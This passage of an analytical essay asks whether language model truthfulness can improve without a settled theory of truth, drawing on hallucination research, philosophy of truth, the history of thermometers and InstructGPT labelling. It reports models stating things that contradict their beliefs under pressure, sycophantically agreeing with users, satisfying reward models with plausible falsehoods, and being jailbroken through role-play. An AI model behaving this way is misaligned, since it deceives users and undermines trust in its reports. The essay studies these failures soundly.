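# Can the truthfulness of language model outputs be improved without a settled model of truth?

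## What truthfulness means and how a language model comes to say false things

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text is likely to continue. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT on these models, and many people now use them to look things up. Some of what the models produce is false. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it presents a specific false or unsupported claim as fact. Although philosophers still disagree about what truth is, researchers have tried to make outputs more truthful by changing the training data, changing how a model generates text, and reading signals from its internal computations.

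In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which dates from 2001. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. Every title and year was wrong. All three titles would suit a machine learning theorist, so nothing in the answers themselves would make a reader suspicious.

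A more truthful answer could give the correct title. "I don't know" would also contain no falsehood, and neither would "something on machine learning, in the early 2000s", which is true but of little help to anyone who wants to cite the work.

The choice matters when comparing models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions that a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or "not attempt." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research as Kalai's paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on these questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Ranking them by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

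### How a model produces an answer

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This step alone can cause errors. "DEEPSEEK" may become D, EEP, SEE and K, and when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out first.

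Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. At every layer the model computes a new vector for the token from its old vector and those of the tokens before it, so the vector at "dissertation" can carry information about whose dissertation it is. These vectors are called hidden states, and the model learns to compute them during training. Some researchers fit small classifiers, called probes, to predict from hidden states whether a statement is true.

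After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 87%. Decoding is the step that picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to these probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

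No step in this loop checks the sentence against the world. Many products now add a web search, which gives the model more text but doesn't change the loop. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability over many dates. Those probabilities held some evidence of uncertainty, but decoding discarded it, so each printed date looks as firm as one to which the model had assigned 99%.

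### What training changes

In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which imitates the text it was trained on, including its errors.

One might hope that a corpus free of errors would yield a model free of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that in general it will not. Their argument starts from a simpler task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the corpus and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can sit this test, because one can count every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability as a "valid" verdict. They then show that

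rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies at that cut-off. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The pretraining objective itself pushes δ towards zero. So a model that cannot tell the right birthday from the wrong ones has to spread its probability over all of them, and most of what it generates will be wrong.

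Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same next-token objective but use a smaller set of example dialogues, from which the model learns to respond like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, they score answers that the model generates and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a program that checks a sum, but often it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

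Both steps shift the probabilities of answers without adding any part that checks them against the facts. Kalai and colleagues still credit this later training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns the same preference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes reward models as imperfect proxies for truthfulness, which a model can satisfy with answers that only sound plausible.

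### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and informativeness

An output is truthful if its factual claims are true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) say in *Truthful AI* that one verifies truthfulness by checking the statement and ignoring the system's beliefs. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia has given a truthful answer, regardless of how it produced that answer.

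A model is honest when what it states agrees with what it internally represents as true. It can be honest and say something false, or be dishonest and say something true. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, a 2020 model, would repeat human misconceptions such as the idea that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. If a model internally represents that superstition as true, its answer is honest but false.

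A model can say something true and still be dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes the proposition that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true because the rate was 11.4%. Suppose a model internally represents the rate as below 5%, and a user asks it for a press statement deploring a rate above 5%. If the model writes the statement, its claim is true but contradicts its internal representation. This can happen because a yes-or-no proposition has only two possible answers, so contradicting the wrong one gives the right one.

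Ren and colleagues built their test to separate honesty from accuracy. They gave a model a prompt with some incentive to state a falsehood. To establish what it believed, they then asked it about the same proposition three times without that incentive, and compared these answers with the first. None of the models whose honesty rates they report was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the figures will have changed since, but the finding is a good reason not to treat a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty.

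"Belief" in this test means a consistent answer when nobody is pressing for a different one, which is a fact about behaviour and may or may not match anything in the hidden states. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly for this reason. They also worry that a system rewarded for false statements, and checked only for honesty, would have an incentive to acquire the false beliefs. And they hold that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. That seems right, because a system that says things it does not believe could say something true by luck once, but not a thousand times in a row.

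Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answers a hundred questions with 70% confidence and gets seventy right is perfectly calibrated, even though thirty of its answers are false. Calibration helps a reader only if the model's text conveys its confidence. Calibration can also be lost in later training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated, and contrast such base models with those that have gone through reinforcement learning.

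Informativeness is how far an answer addresses the question. Yang, Chern and colleagues, in *Alignment for Honesty*, illustrate the issue with a question about who wrote a certain machine learning paper. Before their training the model named the wrong author; afterwards it apologised and said that it could not answer. The apology contains no falsehood and no information. A model that apologised to everybody would be flawlessly truthful and worthless, so evaluators need to score informativeness separately. Yang and colleagues do something close to this when they count the questions that a model used to answer correctly and now declines. (They call the whole behaviour, answering what one knows and admitting what one does not, "honesty". It is nearer to well-judged abstention.)

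### Where the falsehoods come from

Some falsehoods are human errors that the model repeats. The superstition about mirrors appears many times in the corpus, so a model that imitates the corpus well will reproduce it. Getting better at imitation can therefore make a model less truthful. Ren and colleagues recall that on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they repeated the misconceptions more often. Still larger models later reversed the trend.

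Other falsehoods arise where the training data has little or no information. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the data, but a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Training data also stops at some date, so a model without access to newer text will go on naming an office-holder who has since left.

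A gap alone does not produce a falsehood, since the model could abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists largely because scoring rules reward guessing. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation and attributes hallucination to the nature of generative models, arguing that incentives shape behaviour without connecting the model to the world. But Kalai and colleagues also derive the errors of base models from the attempt to fit a distribution of language, without assuming any incentive to bluff. The remaining dispute is about how much changing the incentives can repair afterwards.

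A model may also give a false answer because the user seems to want it, which researchers call sycophancy. Ren and colleagues cite evaluations in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences. A model that names Canberra when asked neutrally for Australia's capital may agree with a user who writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney." A likely cause is that raters reward agreeable answers. Better data would help little, because the model can already produce the right answer.

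### What truth is, and how anyone tells

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) surveys several philosophical accounts of truth. On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. On the coherence theory, it is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Pragmatic theories tie truth to inquiry and practice. Charles Sanders Peirce took the truth to be what investigators would ultimately agree on, and William James took true beliefs to be the ones that prove useful and dependable. Deflationists think there is little about truth to theorize about, because calling "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white.

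These are mostly attempts at a definition, an account of what truth is. A criterion, by contrast, is a mark by which one can judge whether a statement is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) takes the distinction from Richard Kirkham, who separates a "metaphysical" project from a "justification" project. It observes that theorists who confuse the two talk past each other. It places the pragmatists mainly among those who ask how we judge truth and what we do when we call something true, rather than in the metaphysical project.

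The debate over coherence shows how easily a test of truth can be confused with a definition of truth. Brand Blanshard argued that since coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test is infallible, and coherence may be a good but fallible one. The same entry gives the example that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807, a claim no test will ever settle. Most people would say that it is still either true or false. A committed coherence theorist may deny this, but that disagreement is about the definition of truth, and better tests would not end it.

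A library catalogue is a good criterion for checking claims about Kalai's dissertation, but nobody can consult a catalogue for each of the millions of answers used to train a model. Developers instead use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for truth and are easier to obtain. Examples include an answer key, a rater's judgment, the agreement of a model's answers with one another, and a signal from its hidden states. Any of these can be wrong about a particular answer, as a catalogue can. People disagree about whether developers can choose a proxy well without first settling on a definition of truth.

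## Whether improvement requires a definition of truth

If a model answers that Paris is in Belgium, a developer who wants to correct it needs an atlas. It is hard to see what a theory of truth would add, and a principle from the logician Alfred Tarski helps to explain why.

### The argument from Tarski's schema

In 1935 Tarski proposed a condition that any adequate theory of truth for a language has to meet. For every sentence of the language, the theory must imply a statement of this form:

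"Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.

The left side mentions a sentence and the right side is about a city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this schema is a test for theories of truth and not itself a theory, so it leaves open what truth consists in.

1. Every adequate theory of truth implies that "Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.
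2. Anyone can find out from an atlas whether Paris is in France, without holding a theory of truth.
3. So a grader (the person, program or language model that labels answers true or false) can label the sentence without first choosing a theory.

The argument extends to longer answers, because Tarski also showed how the labels of compound sentences follow from those of simple ones. "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true, and "not A" is true if and only if A is not true. In a language whose only simple sentences are "snow is white" and "grass is green", one clause for each of them and those two rules determine when each of infinitely many sentences is true. A grader who has checked the separate claims in a paragraph has therefore checked most of what determines whether the paragraph is true.

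A developer can aim for all the model's claims to be true without a general definition of truth, because the aim stands for a long list: if the model outputs "Paris is in France", then Paris is in France; if it outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", then Canberra is the capital of Australia; and so on. Nobody could write the list out, so we say "everything the model claims is true" instead. Some philosophers, called disquotationalists, think the word "true" exists only to allow such abbreviation. Their standard example is papal infallibility, which would otherwise take a conjunction of everything that any pope will ever say. Someone who thinks "true" has other uses can still accept that it works this way here.

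Deflationists accept the whole argument, since they think the instances of the schema are all there is to say about truth. Correspondence theorists accept the instances but want them explained. Hartry Field objected in 1972 that a clause such as "'snow' refers to snow" does not explain what makes the word refer to snow, and he hoped for a causal account. This may be a serious gap in the philosophy of language, but filling it would not change the facts about Paris.

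Coherence theorists have more trouble with the first premise. If a belief is true whenever it belongs to a coherent system, then "Paris is in Spain" would be true if it belonged to one, wherever Paris was. Coherence theorists usually respond by adopting idealism, the view that the world is not independent of the system of beliefs about it. Paris is then wherever the right system puts it, and the schema holds again.

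The pragmatist Peirce criticized correspondence as a merely "nominal" definition of truth, cut off from experience and doubt, though he did not reject it outright. He would presumably have made the same criticism of Tarski's schema.

Verificationists hold that a claim is true only if someone could in principle verify it. They can accept the schema too, but they reject bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false. One example is the claim that there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone ever to inspect. A realist thinks the claim is true or false, though we will never know which. A verificationist sees no reason to call it true or false. A realist grader would write "unknown" and a verificationist grader "neither", but a model asked about the claim should abstain in both cases.

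The first premise is therefore nearly common ground. The second is more fragile. Tarski's schema applies to sentences whose meaning does not change with the occasion, and "it is raining" has no label until we know where and when. Chatbots' answers are full of phrases like "the current president". And for some claims there is no atlas. (Sentences such as "this sentence is false" make trouble for the schema itself, but they are a rare cause of complaint about chatbots.)

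### Eight statements under five theories

The table below shows how much the choice of theory affects the labels a grader would give to eight outputs. The Einstein sentence is a reply to the question "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", although he won only one. The labels follow from simple versions of the theories, and defenders of each have refinements that would change some of the labels.

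| Output | Correspondence | Coherence | Peirce's pragmatism | Verificationism | Deflationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." | True | True | True | True | True |
| "17 + 25 = 43." | False | False | False | False | False |
| "Einstein won his second Nobel Prize in 1935." | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true | Not true |
| "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street." | False of London, true of the stories | The same, if the system is what people actually believe | False of London, true of the stories | False of London, true of the stories | False of London, true of the stories |
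| "It will rain in Paris on 1 May 2050." | True or false already, if there are facts about the future | No label yet | Whatever inquiry settles on after that day | No label until someone can check | True if it rains |
| "A man of 180 cm is tall." | True or false only if there is a fact about where tallness begins | Varies with the system | Neither, unless inquiry would settle on a line | Neither, if no check could decide | True if he is tall |
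| "Eating meat is wrong." | True only if there is a moral fact to match | Varies with the system | True if inquiry would settle on it | Neither, if no check could decide | True if eating meat is wrong |
| "Economic hardship was the main cause of the French Revolution." | True or false, perhaps unknowably | Varies with the system | True if historians would finally agree on it | Neither, if no evidence could decide | True if it was the main cause |

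The theorists agree about the Berlin Wall and the sum, though for different reasons. A correspondence theorist has to explain what kind of fact a fact about numbers is, but nobody suggests waiting for that explanation before marking the answer 43 wrong.

The Einstein, Holmes and rain examples take some care to label, but theories of truth have little to do with it. A question is neither true nor false, so the grader has to label the answer. She might call the answer about 1935 false, because it implies that Einstein won a second prize, or neither true nor false, because it rests on a prize that never existed. A correspondence theorist or a deflationist could choose either label. Whichever label the grader chooses, the model should have corrected the question.

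For the Holmes claim, the grader needs to know whether the model was talking about London or about the stories. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophy article on hallucination, recalls Bertrand Russell's objection to the coherence theory that a novel may be perfectly consistent without being true. A coherence theorist who wants the usual label must therefore say whose beliefs make up the system. The theorists disagree about the forecast's status today but agree that the weather in Paris on the day would settle it. Until then, the grader can score the model's stated probability instead.

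The labels do differ on the tall man, the meat and the Revolution, but a definition of truth would not resolve those differences. Someone who adopts the correspondence theory still has to find out whether there are moral facts and, if so, what they are. Someone who adopts the coherence theory has to choose a system of beliefs, and a deflationist still has to answer the original question. A theory of truth is therefore unnecessary for the easy outputs and would not be enough to settle the hard ones. I think this is a better argument for doing without one than Tarski's schema alone.

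Pluralists such as Michael Lynch think that truth may amount to correspondence for claims about material objects and to a kind of assertibility for moral claims. A grader who followed Lynch would apply different standards to a claim about a wall and a claim about whether eating meat is wrong, but she could do the same without having heard of pluralism.

A developer can also deal with the hard outputs by training the model to make a different claim. Anyone can check in a library whether "Many historians name economic hardship among the main causes of the French Revolution" is true, and the sentence would get the same label in all five columns. But it is less informative, since a user who asks what caused the Revolution receives only a survey of opinion. Somebody must also decide which claims count as disputed and whose standard applies to them, and those decisions are as much political as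 philosophical.

The table suggests one change to ordinary practice, which is to give graders a third label besides "true" and "false". With only those two, a grader judging whether men are tall has to pick an arbitrary cutoff height, and the model will then learn that cutoff as though it were a fact. A third label avoids this, and some researchers have trained probes with one.

### How thermometers improved without a settled theory

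An atlas settles where Paris is, but developers mostly have to rely on proxies. Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature.

*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book of the same name by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes a problem with measuring a quantity X, such as temperature, that we cannot observe directly. We have to infer X from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), but no experiment can test that law, because the experimenter would already need to know the values of X. Developers face the same problem if X is the truth of an answer and Y is a grader's verdict.

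In 1693 Edmond Halley, quoted in the NYU notes, complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. Agreeing on fixed points only partly solved this. If thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water are each marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26 when the mercury reads 50.

Theories of heat did not settle which thermometer was right. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published experiments in which he mixed hot and cold water and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. Where he calculated 40, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, and he declared that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that every additional degree takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy held different versions of the theory that heat is a fluid, caloric,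 which physicists later abandoned. Dalton argued that the mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, while Haüy thought they must be cooler.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without first deciding which type gave the true temperature. He tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. At 350°C on the air thermometer, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers that held air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault had shown that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but, as Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, he had not proved that it was correct.

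His test needed only the assumption Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. The counterpart for truth is that a claim, taken in one fixed sense, is not both true and false. Almost everyone in the debate about truth accepts this. If two graders give such a claim opposite labels, at least one of them is wrong, and we can know this without a view about what truth is.

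Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to find its own faults, and continue with the corrected version. The definition of temperature developed this way. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, first based an absolute scale on Carnot's theory of heat engines, then revised it in light of Joule's work on energy. Chang's general conclusion, quoted in the NYU notes, is that even if truth is the ultimate aim of science, "it cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement". Scientists judge their progress by other virtues, such as accuracy, consistency and scope.

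Physicists did have some theory of heat to work with, though not a settled one. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, notes that Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer without understanding the conservation of energy, which physicists established only after 1850. It adds that building and calibrating thermometers precisely does rely on theories of heat. The developer likewise lacks a settled theory of truth.

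### When the instruments share an error

Agreement between instruments is good evidence only if they would have gone wrong in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists explain agreement between different procedures by saying that the procedures are sensitive to the same facts. But graders and models can also agree because they learnt from the same text. *Language Without Propositions* cites a finding that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains is considerably more common in large collections of text than the correction. A model that learns from such text may repeat the myth, and a grader model trained on much the same text may then mark it correct.

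A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose two graders each label 90% of a set of yes-or-no claims correctly.

- If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the claims and both are wrong on 1%. They agree on 82%, and about 1 in 82 of the agreed labels is wrong.
- If half of each grader's errors coincide with the other's, they agree on 90%, and 1 in 18 of the agreed labels is wrong.
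- If all their errors coincide, they agree on everything, and 1 in 10 of the labels is wrong.

When graders share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. A developer who sees only the rate of agreement cannot tell two excellent graders from two that make the same mistakes.

In one such case from the history of thermometers, Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, writes that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Regnault's test had a similar limit. Comparing his air thermometers with each other could not have exposed an error common to air, and he never established that air expands evenly with temperature. When he compared air with another gas,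 the readings diverged by almost 3 degrees at around 320°C.

Agreement between measurements is stronger evidence when the instruments work in different ways. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, with alcohol thermometers and with a thermocouple, an electrical device made of two metals. All of them gave about −40°C, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were all wrong by the same amount. A developer can similarly check a claim by looking it up in documents, running the calculation, or asking a specialist. Agreement among three language models is weaker evidence because they work in similar ways and may make the same mistake.

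She also needs fixed points, meaning claims whose labels she has established in some other way, and these may take more work than expected. Even the boiling point of water was hard to fix. De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Physicists ended up using the temperature of steam at standard pressure because it was steadier. An answer key may need similar attention before it is fit to calibrate a grader.

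A further difference is that a kettle's temperature does not depend on the choice of thermometer, whereas a model's answers do depend on the grader once developers train the model on the grader's verdicts. This training may improve the verdicts without making the answers more truthful, and thermometry offers no remedy for that. The precedent therefore gives good support to improving a proxy by comparing it with independent checks, but little to a system in which models grade models without anyone checking the answers against outside sources.

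### Whether a model must represent propositions

*Language Without Propositions* distinguishes two problems. The "truth source problem" is that neither the training data nor the users reliably mark which claims are true. The "truth representation problem" lies inside the model and would remain even if developers trained it only on truths. The article argues that a model must represent truth to avoid hallucinating, and that this requires representing propositions, because only a whole proposition, such as that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia, can be true or false. It argues that current models, whose vectors represent tokens, have no adequate way to represent propositions.

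Much depends on what counts as representing a proposition. By the article's criteria, a model must contain a discrete unit that has a truth value or a probability, can be found and changed on its own, and has some link to a verifiable state of affairs. The article's strongest evidence is an experiment by De Cao and colleagues on changing a single claim. Correcting a model's belief that the capital of Namibia is "Namibia" also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" to a question about the capital of Russia, which suggests that the two claims were not stored separately.

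This is a good reason to test a corrected model on facts that nobody meant to change, but a weaker reason to think that improvement must wait for a new architecture. The article grants that current models represent propositions, though each one is spread over a vast number of vectors and has no separate place of its own. Much of the work on probes tests whether a spread-out representation is good enough to separate true statements from false ones.

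The article also reports that researchers have made major gains in accuracy by splitting a model's output into single claims and verifying each. It objects, correctly, that hallucinations persist, but a model that hallucinates less often is still an improvement. The article concludes that representing propositions is necessary for *avoiding* hallucinations, and even this looks too strong as a general principle about machines. A pocket calculator reliably displays true sums without having a unit that represents the proposition that 17 and 25 make 42. The comparison is limited, because the calculator's designers built in the arithmetic and nobody knows how to build in all of geography.

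Pretraining sets the weights of every layer in a language model, and later training adjusts them. Part of the article's case for a new architecture gets this wrong. David Chalmers has suggested that a model's middle layers can store factual associations, and the article replies that these layers take shape only in post-training, through patches that interfere with one another. The article proposes giving each basic proposition something like its own direction in the model's vector space, at right angles to the rest, so that changing one would not affect the others. It presents this as a speculative research programme and leaves open whether it is feasible.

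If the programme succeeded, developers would have a better place to store claims, but they would still have to decide which claims to store as true. The article takes truth to be correspondence to facts, but it accepts a sufficiently reliable proxy for the facts, such as a curated knowledge base. A Peircean or a deflationist could fill that knowledge base with the same entries. If the objection is right, it shows that models need better representations of propositions, but not that anyone needs a definition of truth.

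### Whether truth is what a community accepts

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, start from a similar observation, that a language model learns from text and has no senses. They propose changing the account of truth rather than the model. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that the meaning of a sentence lies in the inferences that speakers accept. For example, speakers accept the inference from "she has twenty dollars" to "she can buy a twenty-dollar paperback." The inference is not logically valid, since there may be no bookshop nearby, but on Brandom's view its acceptance is part of what the words mean. On this view, calling a claim true expresses one's commitment to it rather than reporting a relation between the claim and the world.

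From this, Arai and Tsugawa develop a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, in which a community's practices determine what is true. For a chatbot, the relevant practice is the human feedback that trains its reward model, in which a low rating works as a sanction against the claim. They add that models can also rate one another without people.

If they are right, a reward model's verdicts help determine what is true, so the model could not be badly wrong about it. There would then be hardly any gap between truth and this proxy, and truthfulness would be remarkably easy to achieve.

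One of Arai and Tsugawa's own examples shows what is wrong with letting raters' approval settle what is true. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say that apples are rainbow-colored. Arai and Tsugawa use the case to show that nothing guarantees a connection between the model and the world. Now suppose that the raters also approve of the answer. If their approval settles what is true, the answer is true. But the apples have not changed, and by Tarski's schema "Apples are rainbow-colored" is true only if apples are rainbow-colored. Arai and Tsugawa also write that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model, and it is hard to see what the raters could be distorting if their approval determined what is true.

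Defenders of the consensus theory could answer that the community includes everyone who has ever picked an apple, not just the raters. Brandom would have some sympathy with this, since he distinguishes what people do from what it would be correct to do. The raters could then be mistaken, and growers and greengrocers could overrule them. But then a grader should label the answer by looking at apples, as a correspondence theorist would. The consensus theory would give the usual labels in the examples of the Berlin Wall and the sum, and would differ from its rivals only on the tall man, the meat and the Revolution.

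The narrower reading works worst when models rate each other. If two models had both learned the myth about the brain, each would rate the other's answers as correct, and their shared error would count as true.

Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge a fundamental and unresolved mismatch between Brandom's theory, which deals in discrete propositions, and language models, which compute with continuous vectors. Still, their account describes one part of current practice fairly well. When a model learns whether to say that eating meat is wrong, the raters' approval may be the only standard in its training, so it matters a great deal who the raters are.

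## Who decides which answers count as true

In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors helped by comparing the model's answers and marking the better ones, and OpenAI used their choices to train the reward model. Other people had already made decisions that shaped those answers, and others later judged the finished model. *Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) follows InstructGPT through its production. The model is long obsolete, but developers still use the same basic steps.

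### From a web page to a label

OpenAI's engineers first chose which collections of text to use for pretraining. One of them, WebText2, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so those users unknowingly decided which pages it included. Nobody decided whether a particular sentence was true. At this stage, a claim gains weight mainly by appearing often. Munn and colleagues cite a finding that one model tended to answer with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was the rarer "Namibia".

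OpenAI then collected prompts from its customers for further training. Customers had to know that the model existed, join a waiting list and, for more than limited use, pay by credit card. Munn and colleagues therefore expect that early prompts came disproportionately from programmers, hobbyists and entrepreneurs. These customers had no say in which answers were right, but they influenced which subjects the labellers would correct. A model trained this way may be corrected often on software but very rarely on asylum support.

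OpenAI's staff wrote instructions telling labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, so somebody has to rank them. In their paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers say that they put helpfulness first when collecting the training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Suppose one answer is useful but contains a small error, and another is correct but useless. A labeller following these priorities could prefer the first answer in training and the second in the evaluation without changing her mind about any fact.

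Labelling instructions also don't cover every case. Munn and colleagues note that workers on some tasks still have to guess, even with 50-page manuals. OpenAI's paper reports that two InstructGPT labellers shown the same pair of answers preferred the same one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That figure is hard to interpret. If one answer is always better and each labeller independently picks it five times in six, two labellers will agree 72% of the time. But they would also agree about that often if they agreed on the facts and differed only over style and length. To find out how often labellers disagree about truth, a developer has to ask them about it separately.

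Most of the disagreement then disappears in training. A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score *r*, and developers fit it so that

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

If 70% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model's fitted scores for the two answers differ by about 0.85. If 95% prefer A, they differ by about 2.9. The scores therefore preserve some information about the split, but reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring answer in both cases. So a 70:30 split can produce a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time, in the same tone it uses for settled facts such as the boiling point of water.

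Majority voting among labellers does little harm when the question is a sum, but it does more when the minority knows something the majority does not. Munn and colleagues imagine a labeller who is not an antelope specialist but knows that antelopes eat, breathe and reproduce. She can reject an answer that says they live without food, but she will probably accept one that misstates how long they carry their young. Two more labellers like her would outvote a zoologist.

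### Whether the standards are incompatible

Munn and colleagues argue that this process blends several theories of truth. Pretraining resembles a consensus theory, because the model learns to predict what many people have written. The instruction to be helpful resembles a pragmatic theory. Labellers apply a correspondence theory when they reject an answer because objects fall downwards or unicorns do not exist, and a coherence theory when they reason from what they already know about animals. Munn and colleagues call the result an "operationalization of truth", in which a company can adjust the mix of theories for helpfulness, harmlessness or profit. The finished model applies these mixed standards with unwavering confidence, and its users don't see the disagreements behind its answers.

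This confuses criteria of truth with definitions of truth. An engineer can train a model on web text because there is a lot of it, without believing that whatever the web repeats is true. A labeller can likewise prefer a helpful answer without thinking that its helpfulness makes it true. Criteria can conflict in a particular case, as the thermometers did, without being incompatible.

The charge is more convincing when applied to the reward, which is a single number covering helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A model can get a higher reward by becoming more helpful and slightly less truthful, and nobody can tell from the score alone that this has happened.

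Even so, a mixed standard can remove clear errors, as an experiment by Munn and colleagues shows. They prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size with "Two plus two equals" 100 times each, and allowed one word in reply. Some of the larger models were wrong up to a quarter of the time. The typical wrong answer was "five", as the Party insists in George Orwell's *1984*. "One plus one" and "three plus three" produced much less variation, which suggests that the models were repeating a famous quotation and not just failing at arithmetic. Training on human feedback removed the error from every model but one.

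The labellers did not have to agree on a theory of truth to mark "five" wrong.

Munn and colleagues instead suggest that the larger models were more sensitive to a "literary truth", and that someone who wants literary associations should pick a model without the extra training, while someone who wants the agreed expert answer should pick one with it. But their own test of ChatGPT makes that choice look unnecessary. Its training had removed the error, so it never answered "five" to the sum on its own, but it still correctly replied "five" when they asked what the Party in *1984* said the answer was.

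Every labeller knows that two plus two is four, but the experiment provides little evidence about claims that none of the 40 labellers could check. When judging those claims, they may well reward whatever sounds right. Munn and colleagues also warn that such training can be superficial. On the day ChatGPT was released, users found that they could get false or dangerous text from it by asking it to pretend or to write a stage play.

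### Answer keys and fact-checkers

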